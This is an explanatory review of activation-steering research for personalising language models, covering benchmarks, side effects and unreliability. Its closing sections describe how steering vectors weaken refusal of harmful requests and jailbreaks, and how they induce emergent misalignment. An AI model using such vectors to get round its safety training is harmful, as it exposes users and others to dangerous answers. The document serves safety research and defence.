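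A test of changing tastes used only earlier texts to personalise headlines from three later periods. FleetPilot had the best score on eight of the nine measures. Its ROUGE-1 lead over OPPU was small in the first two periods and larger in the third, where it scored 0.1782 and OPPU scored 0.1560.

FleetPilot slows the model modestly. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, 200 headlines took 72 seconds with FleetPilot and 63 without it. The increase was 15 per cent for headlines, 6 per cent for abstracts and 16 per cent for web actions. Finding the right vectors takes most of the extra time.

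### GLASS: steering without examples in the prompt

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* introduced GLASS in July 2026. This method is a cleaner test of steering because it adds nothing from the user's history to the prompt. GLASS combines two vectors. The one for the user's overall style comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero number represents one recognisable feature, such as a formal tone or a mention of football. To build this vector, GLASS converts the activations from all the user's past texts into these longer lists, averages the lists and converts the result back to the original length.

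The GLASS paper argues that the long lists of features separate style from subject. There is some reason to doubt this, because GLASS averages all the features, including those for the subject, and the conversion back is linear. The result therefore equals the ordinary average activation minus whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Removing that part could help if it is mostly noise, but it would not remove the subject.

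GLASS was tested on Llama 3 8B with 200 users. GPT-5 judged how well each text matched the user's style, preferences and choice of content, on a scale from 1 (generic or unrelated text) to 5. Each table cell gives ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, followed by GPT-5's average score.

| Method | News headlines | Paper titles | Product reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.155 / 1.12 | 0.443 / 1.13 | 0.125 / 1.10 | 0.106 / 1.08 |
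| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 0.126 / 1.29 | 0.227 / 1.47 | 0.110 / 1.31 | 0.128 / 1.49 |
| OPPU | 0.178 / 1.96 | 0.454 / 2.01 | 0.177 / 1.98 | 0.128 / 1.92 |
| Average activation as the vector | 0.156 / 1.77 | 0.418 / 1.97 | 0.165 / 1.87 | 0.117 / 1.75 |
| StyleVector | 0.173 / 1.95 | 0.451 / 2.02 | 0.177 / 1.98 | 0.127 / 1.85 |
| GLASS | 0.187 / 2.09 | 0.488 / 2.16 | 0.174 / 2.13 | 0.128 / 1.99 |

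GLASS had the highest judge score on all four tasks, but its best score, 2.16 out of 5, is much closer to "generic" than to a strong match. The row for the average activation shows that steering with an unfiltered average hardly changed the word overlap on headlines and reduced it on paper titles. This is relevant to CONFST, which steers with a filtered average, though filtering might help.

Adding the user's own past titles to the prompt unexpectedly almost halved the overlap for new titles, from 0.443 to 0.227. Examples also lowered the headline score, whereas Du and colleagues found that they raised it on the same benchmark. The wording of the prompts is a likely cause. They introduced the examples with "For your reference" and included an instruction to answer directly, but no instruction to write like the user. Any text the model added after the title would also lower the overlap, because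 ROUGE-1 penalises extra words.

The ranking of steering methods also varies between studies. GLASS also tested Fints, an earlier method from the FleetPilot team, and found that it did worse than StyleVector on headlines. In the FleetPilot experiments, the team's newer method did better than StyleVector. In both studies, the researchers' own method won most of the comparisons, which often happens when a team knows how to tune its own system better than the others.

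### AxBench and the prompt that was hard to beat

Control studies begin with an explicit target. The main benchmark is AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It has 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and tests whether a method can bring each concept into the answers to ordinary requests. A language model judges every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appears, whether the answer is relevant to the request, and whether it is fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

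score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets a combined score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the combined score is 0, so a method can't score well by filling every answer with the concept at the expense of relevance and fluency.

*Steer Like the LLM* repeats the original scores. On the smaller model, prompting scored 0.731, LoRA 0.641 and mean-difference steering 0.178. On the larger model, they scored 1.075, 0.602 and 0.322. ReFT-r1, a steering method that trains its vector, scored 0.509 on the smaller model and 0.630 on the larger. Prompting with a simple instruction thus beat both personalised LoRA weights and every steering method in this comparison.

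Five people each rated 30 of the steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves, which is only moderately well. Averages over hundreds of concepts are therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

Because prompting works so well, engineers can try to copy what it does inside the model. *Steer Like the LLM* introduced prompt steering replacement (PSR) for this purpose in May 2026.

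To train PSR, engineers write an instruction, such as one asking for humour, and collect answers in which the model followed it. They then run each answer through the model with and without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations at each token is the effect of the instruction. This effect is strongest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could have continued differently.

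A fixed vector can't reproduce this pattern, so PSR calculates a different strength for each token:

h becomes h + αλ(h)z

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the direction, and w and b determine how much of it each activation receives. Suppose w·h + b is 0.8 at the start of a sentence and −0.3 in the middle of a phrase. With α = 2, PSR adds 1.6z at the first position and nothing at the second. Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The S-PSR version steers a single layer, and the A-PSR version steers all of them.

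PSR therefore requires both optimisation and instructions, because it trains through the language model and somebody has to write the prompt it imitates.

In return, it is the first steering method in these comparisons to beat prompting on several tests. In one, the researchers steered three models with 3 to 8 billion weights towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating answers. They adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then scored how clearly the trait showed, from 0 to 100:

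| Model | Prompting | A-PSR | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

A-PSR also set records on AxBench, scoring 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one. Its answers expressed the concept more clearly than prompted answers did but were less relevant to the request. On the smaller model, it scored 1.43 out of 2 for relevance, compared with 1.76 for prompting.

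Formatting instructions, such as writing in lower case or adding a title, were harder. Steering alone beat prompting on two of four models, but Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9 per cent of the instructions with the best steering method and 85.7 per cent with prompting. Part of the problem is that some of these instructions contain a number. One direction can represent "divide the answer into sections", but it cannot specify three sections. For the same reason, a vector could make Ines's work answers shorter but could not set a length of 90 words.

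Using both methods together gave the best results. Adding S-PSR to the written instruction raised accuracy from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent on Gemma 2 9B and from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent on Mistral 7B. Coherence hardly changed on Gemma but fell by six points out of 100 on Mistral.

### SteerScope: counting the side effects

AxBench measures only two side effects, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a broader set of tests called SteerScope and compares 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures. One covers the target effect and eleven cover side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and the handling of harmful requests. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

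For each of eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divided the decline by the range of its scale, then averaged the results into a composite score. A score of 0.10 means the measures got worse by a tenth of their range on average. The team repeated the tests at different steering strengths, because a method can look harmless when it is too weak to do anything.

Every activation steering method that produced a stronger target effect than prompting also produced greater side effects. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who cares most about a strong target effect might still reasonably accept A-PSR's side effects.

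The composite weights all eleven measures equally, which is debatable, since a company might care more about harmful requests than about mathematics. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in more than 99.8 per cent of cases no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they favoured sets that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, this was true in 89 per cent of cases on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger.

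The next table shows how scores changed from the unsteered model in their tests on 50 concepts with English requests. The scales run from 0 to 2, and each cell lists the smaller model first.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 1.03 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
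| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 1.18 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.35 |

A-PSR had the highest combined score on both models, as it did on AxBench, but it lost more relevance than prompting. The mean-difference method did worse than prompting on every measure. On the larger model, it achieved less than half of prompting's target effect and lost about ten times as much relevance.

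Yang and colleagues found that optimisation-free steering methods generally have a worse balance of target effect and side effects than methods that learn their intervention, whereas Song and colleagues' third premise is that the lack of optimisation is an advantage of steering. On the larger model, the mean difference had the highest combined gain of the eight optimisation-free methods, at 0.35, and none of the others gained more than 0.12. Seven of the eleven learned methods gained more than 0.57.

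Training alone doesn't guarantee success, since three of the learned methods gained less than 0.06. As a control, Yang and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector from shuffled labels, so that it no longer represented the concept. This vector gained 0.03, about as much as several of the methods being tested.

They suggest that learned methods benefit from feedback. Training shows whether a change makes the wanted answer more likely, but an average of activations is never checked against what the model writes. Prompting doesn't need this feedback because developers have already trained the model to follow instructions.

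SteerScope did not test CONFST among its 23 methods, but CONFST is also optimisation-free, so SteerScope's results give a reason to expect side effects from it.

The amount of data also matters for personalisation. The main tests used 144 labelled answers per concept, half expressing the concept and half not, and few users would supply such a set. With 24 labelled answers, the combined gain on the larger model was 0.91 for A-PSR, 0.21 for the mean difference and 0.09 for LoRA. Prompting, which needs no examples, gained 1.06. A-PSR's result is less impressive because the method also learns from a written instruction.

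### Why the results conflict

Control studies test explicit preferences, because the prompt describes the target concept and the model only has to follow the description. FleetPilot and GLASS test implicit preferences, which require the model to infer what is typical of a writer from their old headlines. Prompting can easily be better at the first task and worse at the second.

The named concepts also make side effects more visible. SteerScope's prompts ask the model to mention the concept even when it "seems out of context". If the concept is contract law and the question is about soup, a stronger target effect almost has to make the answer less relevant. A user's style rarely conflicts with the subject in this way, because an answer can be short, formal or full of explanations and still be about soup. Steering toward a personal style may therefore reduce relevance less than SteerScope suggests.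 But prompting reduced relevance much less than steering did under the same conflict, so the comparison between the methods is still informative.

The quality of the prompts differed even more, and it can determine whether a steering method outperforms prompting. For SteerScope, a language model wrote a separate instruction for each concept. Yang and colleagues also tested a cruder prompt, one fixed sentence with the name of the concept inserted. On the larger model, the crude prompt lost 0.51 points of relevance, compared with 0.04 for the tailored instruction. On the smaller model, four activation steering methods had a higher combined gain than the crude prompt, but only two had a higher gain than the tailored one.

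The personalisation studies used relatively crude prompts that contained examples from the user's history. Neither study compared steering with a good written profile, such as "begins headlines with a number and addresses parents directly". Such a profile would turn an implicit preference into an explicit one, the kind that prompting handles best. The comparison with weak prompts shows that steering can extract something from a user's history that examples alone don't convey. It is still unknown whether steering extracts more than a language model could write down in a sentence.

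FleetPilot's result is easier to reconcile with SteerScope because its prompt contains retrieved text. Du and colleagues compared prompting plus steering with prompting alone, while Yang and colleagues compared steering alone with prompting alone. Adding a vector to a prompt can improve results even if the vector alone performs worse than the prompt alone. This happened in the formatting tests with PSR on Gemma 2 9B, where steering did worse than prompting but the combination did better than either.

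This explanation doesn't work for GLASS, which uses no retrieved text. Its apparent advantage over prompting is weaker evidence than its small lead over OPPU, because the prompting baseline had lower word-overlap scores than the unpersonalised model on three of the four tasks, while OPPU's adapters clearly improved on that model.

The two groups also measure success differently. Suppose a journalist's real headline is "Five Cheap Dinners Your Kids Will Love". One model writes "Cheap Dinners for Kids" and another writes "5 Budget Suppers Your Children Will Adore". The second is much closer to the journalist's style, but it shares only two words with the original and scores 0.29 on ROUGE-1. The first shares three words, is shorter, and scores 0.55.

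Word overlap therefore misses some successful imitation and rewards some text that only matches the topic. It also detects few side effects, though very garbled text tends to score badly. A judge can recognise that "budget suppers" means "cheap dinners", and the GLASS researchers used one for this reason. But their judge didn't score relevance or fluency separately, so its scores can't show whether steering's better style came with the losses in relevance and fluency that SteerScope measured.

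Neither kind of score fits Ines well. She only rates answers, so there is no answer of her own to compare with the model's. Testing an answer for brevity would miss half of her preference, because she wants short answers about a budget but not about a stew. A suitable test would take several people with histories like hers and give the same model a written profile, a set of retrieved examples, a steering vector, or a prompt and a vector together. Those people would then rate the answers without knowing which method produced them. None of the comparisons in this section used such a test.

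### From small open models to the strongest ones

All the steering results above come from models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights, most of them released in 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, but their developers keep the weights private. Outside researchers can prompt them but can't add a vector to their activations, so only the developers could repeat the full comparison on them.

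Results from the two Gemma models don't show a consistent effect of size, and two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend. In SteerScope, the larger model lost less relevance under both prompting and A-PSR, and A-PSR's lead over prompting in the combined score was 0.15, up from 0.10 with the smaller model. On AxBench, however, its lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.05.

Prompting's advantage for stated preferences probably carries over to newer models, because it depends on instruction following, which has improved a great deal since Gemma 2. Newer models also retain preferences better over long conversations. The same improvements may narrow the gap between crude and carefully written prompts.

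It is harder to predict what will happen with implicit preferences. A stronger model should learn more from the same examples, leaving less for a vector to add, so FleetPilot's gain of 1.5 points on web actions might disappear. But the tests of prompting described earlier show that even GPT-6 Astra often fails to infer an unstated change in a preference, and that Claude Opus 5 applies remembered preferences where they don't belong. Another method could still help, but we can't tell from the experiments on small models whether steering would.

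## How steering fails: strength, unreliable inputs and safety

The strength setting α gives control over steering only if changing it has a predictable effect. If Ines's work answers were slightly too long, she would expect a slightly stronger push towards brevity to shorten them all a little without changing their accuracy or tone. In experiments, however, the same push often improves one answer and makes another worse.

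### Why a stronger push breaks the text

In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by e^(αM), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. M is higher for tokens that are more typical of the wanted texts than of the unwanted ones. Suppose a vector represents joy, and the next token could be "the" (M = 0), "pleased" (M = 1) or "ecstatic" (M = 2):

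| Strength α | "the" | "pleased" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At a strength of 2, the text is clearly happier and still has enough ordinary words to form sentences. At 5, the model picks "ecstatic" almost nine times out of ten and can hardly write a sentence. When the researchers steered real models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens similarly included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

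Real models rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so a long steering vector also shrinks everything else in the activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and we add α times a steering vector of length 1 that lies at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original activation keeps 98 per cent of its weight at α = 2, 71 per cent at α = 10 and only 10 per cent at α = 100, which leaves the model with little information about Ines's question.

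Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the engineer first set a limit on how much worse the model may become at predicting ordinary text, then look for the strength with the clearest target effect within that limit. This makes the search more orderly, but someone still has to decide how much loss of quality Ines would accept.

### A range that moves

The usable range of steering strengths depends on the model and the preference, as the CONFST experiments suggested. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured this with yes-or-no questions about personality traits. They used two models with eight billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, and recorded the probability of the answer that matched the trait. They made the steering stronger by applying it at more layers, starting with those that had the largest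 average effect when steered alone.

| Trait and model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to create allies, Llama | 81.2% | 90.3% | 89.2% | 80.6% |
| Desire to create allies, Aya | 96.2% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 90.2% |
| Cognitive enhancement, Llama | 74.2% | 83.4% | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| Cognitive enhancement, Aya | 88.1% | 88.8% | 89.1% | 89.4% |

For the first trait, one layer was best in both models, and three layers did more harm than good. For the second trait, two layers were best in Llama, while Aya was still improving at three.

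The averages combine larger effects in opposite directions. On the 44 of 100 questions about creating allies where Llama was not already almost certain of the matching answer, steering three layers raised the probability of that answer by an average of 39 percentage points. The average over all 100 still fell slightly, so the probability must have dropped by about 32 points on average for the other 56. As in Im and Li's experiments, steering made results worse on questions where the model didn't need it.

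### Unreliable from one question to the next

Steering vectors that work on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024, and Braun (2025) summarises their findings and those of others in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Tan, Chanin and colleagues could not steer some behaviours at all, and their vectors transferred poorly to prompts that differed from those used to build them.

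In a master's thesis, Braun investigated why steering is unreliable, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, Braun calculated a mean-difference vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. The size of the effect varied greatly between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour.

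Steering was more likely to work when the activation differences from the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Suppose three differences have length 1 and point at 0, 10 and −10 degrees. Their average has a length of 0.99 and points nearly the same way as all three. If they point at 0, 80 and −80 degrees, the average has a length of only 0.45 and is almost at right angles to two of them, so adding it moves those two cases only slightly in the direction of their own differences. The differences lined up well with the steering vector for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, but were scattered for the six hardest.

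The other predictor was how clearly the wanted and unwanted activations separated along the vector. Braun measured this as

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group

Suppose wanted activations average 1 along the steering direction and unwanted ones average −1. If the spread within each group is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Some unwanted activations are then already further along the direction than the average wanted one, and steering pushes them even further.

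Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour.

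That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is a correlation in one model from 2023. It doesn't show whether the model represents one behaviour in a complicated way or people have put several simple behaviours under one label. Ines's preference is an example of the latter, because it has opposite directions for work and cooking. A company could at least measure the agreement between pairs as an easy early warning before it turns a vector on.

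Steering vectors are also less reliable when the user's history is short. Most of Braun's vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the 500-pair vector when built from about 100 pairs, and above 0.95 when built from 150. The vectors for hard-to-steer behaviours needed the most pairs to stabilise. Ines has given only sixty ratings, fewer than the number of pairs used in either case.

### Choosing when and how to steer

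If steering harms answers that don't need it, one remedy is to switch it off for them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a gate in *FineSteer*. They collect the activations of questions that need steering and find the few directions in which these vary most. For a new question, the gate subtracts the average from the activation and measures what share of the squared length of what remains lies in those directions. If what remains is (3, 4) and only the first number belongs to the gate's directions, the share is 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would steer this question.

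FineSteer's second stage builds a vector for the question. It groups past corrections into clusters, combines the clusters' average directions using weights suited to the question, and adds a small learned adjustment.

The researchers used FineSteer to make models more truthful and better at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with one type of jailbreak and a set of school maths problems:

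| Version | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks blocked | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.4% | 4% | 97% |
| FineSteer without the gate | 54.8% | 97% | 34% |
| FineSteer without question-specific vectors | 50.9% | 88% | 94% |
| Full FineSteer | 54.3% | 97% | 95% |

The gate prevented nearly all the damage to maths, kept almost all of the target effect and added very little time to each answer. But FineSteer needs labelled questions, each with a preferred and an undesired answer, and its second stage needs training. A version of the gate trained on 2,000 ordinary questions worked about as well as the standard one.

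Ines could not supply that much data. A company could instead use many people's questions to train one gate for work questions and another for cooking questions, and personalize only the vectors.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects from several steering directions without gradient training. It clusters the wanted and unwanted activations separately, then pairs each unwanted cluster with a wanted one to get a direction. For each new input, it uses the direction that best fits the current activation.

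They tested it on questions that invite common misconceptions, scoring answers for both truth and informativeness. Across six models, the combined score was on average 9.9 per cent higher, and up to 23.5 per cent higher, than with the best method that treated every input the same way. The method needs more tuning, however. The ranges they searched allow 45 combinations of strength, number of attention heads and number of clusters, compared with nine for the similar method with a fixed direction.

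IDEEA might still fail for Ines because of how it pairs the clusters. It favors pairings whose directions are similar, on the assumption that they all serve the same concept. The right pairing for her turns long work answers into short ones and short cooking answers into long ones, so its two directions are opposite. A wrong pairing would turn long work answers into long cooking answers and short cooking answers into short work answers, which are also opposite directions. In a simple symmetrical case, the rule would therefore not favor the right pairing over the wrong one.

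Nelwan and Wicaksono choose layers for each question instead. They trained a small network to predict which layers would respond best, and a classifier to predict whether "yes" or "no" matched the trait. On questions with room to improve, the system with three layers achieved 93 per cent of the best possible gain on Llama and 66 per cent on Aya. It needed 900 labelled questions per trait. A simpler system used the same classifier to switch between two fixed sets of layers, and did as well or better in 19 of 24 comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting which answer to push towards. For Ines too, the hard part is recognising whether she wants a short or long answer.

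### Several preferences at once

A user may also want two things in the same answer. Suppose Ines wants her work answers to be concise and to sound expert. The simplest method is to add both steering vectors, but *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that these two partly oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.45 in a Llama model with three billion weights.

If both vectors have length 1, adding them moves the activation towards conciseness by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the second vector cancels almost half the effect of the first. Differences in length can make this worse. For another set of traits, the researchers found that the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If the "expert" vector were 2.8 times as long as the "concise" one, the movement towards conciseness would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, and the answers would become less concise.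 Ghasemi and colleagues say CONFST shares this weakness, because it also adds vectors together.

Their own method, ORBIT, rotates activations. At each token, it finds the wanted traits that the activation points away from and combines their directions into one target, giving more weight to those that are furthest off. It then turns the part of the activation that concerns these traits towards the target, keeping its length the same, and leaves the remainder unchanged. For example, if the relevant part is (−3, 4) and the target is (1, 0), the result is (5, 0). A further small push helps when a trait is barely present, but its strength does need tuning.

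The researchers tested ORBIT on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using five conversational tones and five personality traits. GPT-4o mini scored each wanted trait from 0 to 10. These are the average scores for tones in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Tones steered at once | Unsteered | Added vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.86 | 5.80 | 6.14 |
| Two | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Three | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

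ORBIT's gain fell from 2.3 points with one tone to 0.5 with three. With three tones, simply adding the vectors gave a slightly higher average. Because an average can rise when one tone improves a lot and another gets worse, the researchers also used a measure that is positive only if every wanted trait improves. ORBIT scored above zero on this measure in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of traits, though in one case by only 0.02. Individual answers were less dependable. With two personality traits in the smallest model, an average of 57 per cent of the wanted traits improved per answer.

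*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vectors apart by adding them at different layers. The paper reports that the layer most receptive to a trait changes as the model generates text. Before each new token, SYNC compares recent activations with each trait's vector at every layer, corrects for the usual level of similarity, and assigns each trait to the layer where it stands out most from the other traits. While the model processes the prompt, SYNC adds an average of all the vectors at every layer.

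One study tested SYNC, a steering method, on two models with seven undesirable traits, such as power-seeking and sycophancy, and measured how steeply each trait's score rose with steering strength. SYNC had the steepest rise in 21 of 28 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant. For power-seeking in Llama, its slope was 0.37, compared with 0.22 for separate layers chosen in advance and 0.03 for one averaged vector. But for sycophancy in Mistral, one version of SYNC had a slope of about zero, while the layers chosen in advance reached 0.30.

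When the researchers added SYNC's parts one at a time, most of the improvement came from steering the prompt. Choosing layers as the model writes gave a significant further gain in the traits' own scores in only one of the combinations they tested, so changing layers may not be the main reason for SYNC's success.

Both methods can help with preferences that one answer can satisfy together, but not with Ines's opposite wishes for work and cooking.

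### Effects on safety

Steering for one trait can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Earlier research found that models represent refusal partly as a direction in their activations. If a trait's vector points partly against that direction, adding it weakens refusal, even if the trait is unrelated to safety.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affects safety in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They steered the models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them 100 harmful requests, both plain and with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of requests that got harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. With plain requests the change was usually below 15 points, but one 14-billion-weight model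 gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of them without steering and 42 per cent when steered towards self-awareness.

A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect, which depended much more closely on how far the trait's vector overlapped with the refusal direction. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in successful attacks in five of the six models, with no clear relation in the smallest. Openness and sycophancy generally weakened refusal, while vectors that pointed the same way as refusal made models turn down harmless requests too.

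Subtracting the overlapping part from each vector typically reduced the disturbance by only 15 to 25 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may restore what the subtraction removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes searching for an adjusted vector that restores safety, while limiting how much of the wanted effect is lost and how many harmless requests the model refuses. The search sacrifices some of the simplicity that made steering attractive.

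The vectors in these tests did not come from individual users, but ordinary preferences, such as wanting a more open or agreeable assistant, may carry a similar risk. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that steering models to follow output formats made jailbreaks more successful, and that even random vectors can weaken refusal.

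Both Cao and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering can cause emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Cao and colleagues derived a vector from the task of writing insecure code and applied it to a model with 27 billion weights. The unsteered model gave almost no harmful answers, while the steered one gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, and did so more often overall than a model fine-tuned on the same task. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made the model less safe.

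Harmful answers became more common as steering strength rose, then less common as the text broke down. They were most common at strengths where the model could still write coherently, so an engineer who checks only for fluency could choose an unsafe setting.

These vectors came from deliberately unsafe training data, so the result is little evidence that a vector for a preference such as short emails would be harmful. The greater concern is a history in which someone has rewarded flattery or reckless advice. Fine-tuning on that history, or storing it in memory, can cause harm too, so safety alone isn't enough to choose between the three approaches. Steering can also improve safety, as FineSteer's results with jailbreaks show, but a company still can't assume that a vector built from a harmless preference is safe.

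### Who can reach the activations

Steering needs access to the model's internals, so, as Wicaksana and colleagues point out for SYNC, it can't work on one behind an API, an interface that lets other software exchange text with the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can steer it. If Ines uses a closed assistant, she can type an instruction today, but she can use steering only if the provider builds it in.

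The provider would then decide which preferences can be steered, how strongly, and whether Ines can see or reset each setting. It would have good reason to bar users from uploading their own vectors, because some would use them to weaken refusals. A fixed menu of tested sliders, such as "shorter" or "more formal", would be safer but would cover only preferences that many people share.

A vector made from one person's history would need its own safety tests, just as a personal adapter would. Because its effects change with strength, the provider would have to repeat those tests across the range of available strengths. Testing five strengths with 200 questions each would require 1,000 answers per user, and more whenever the vector or the model changes.
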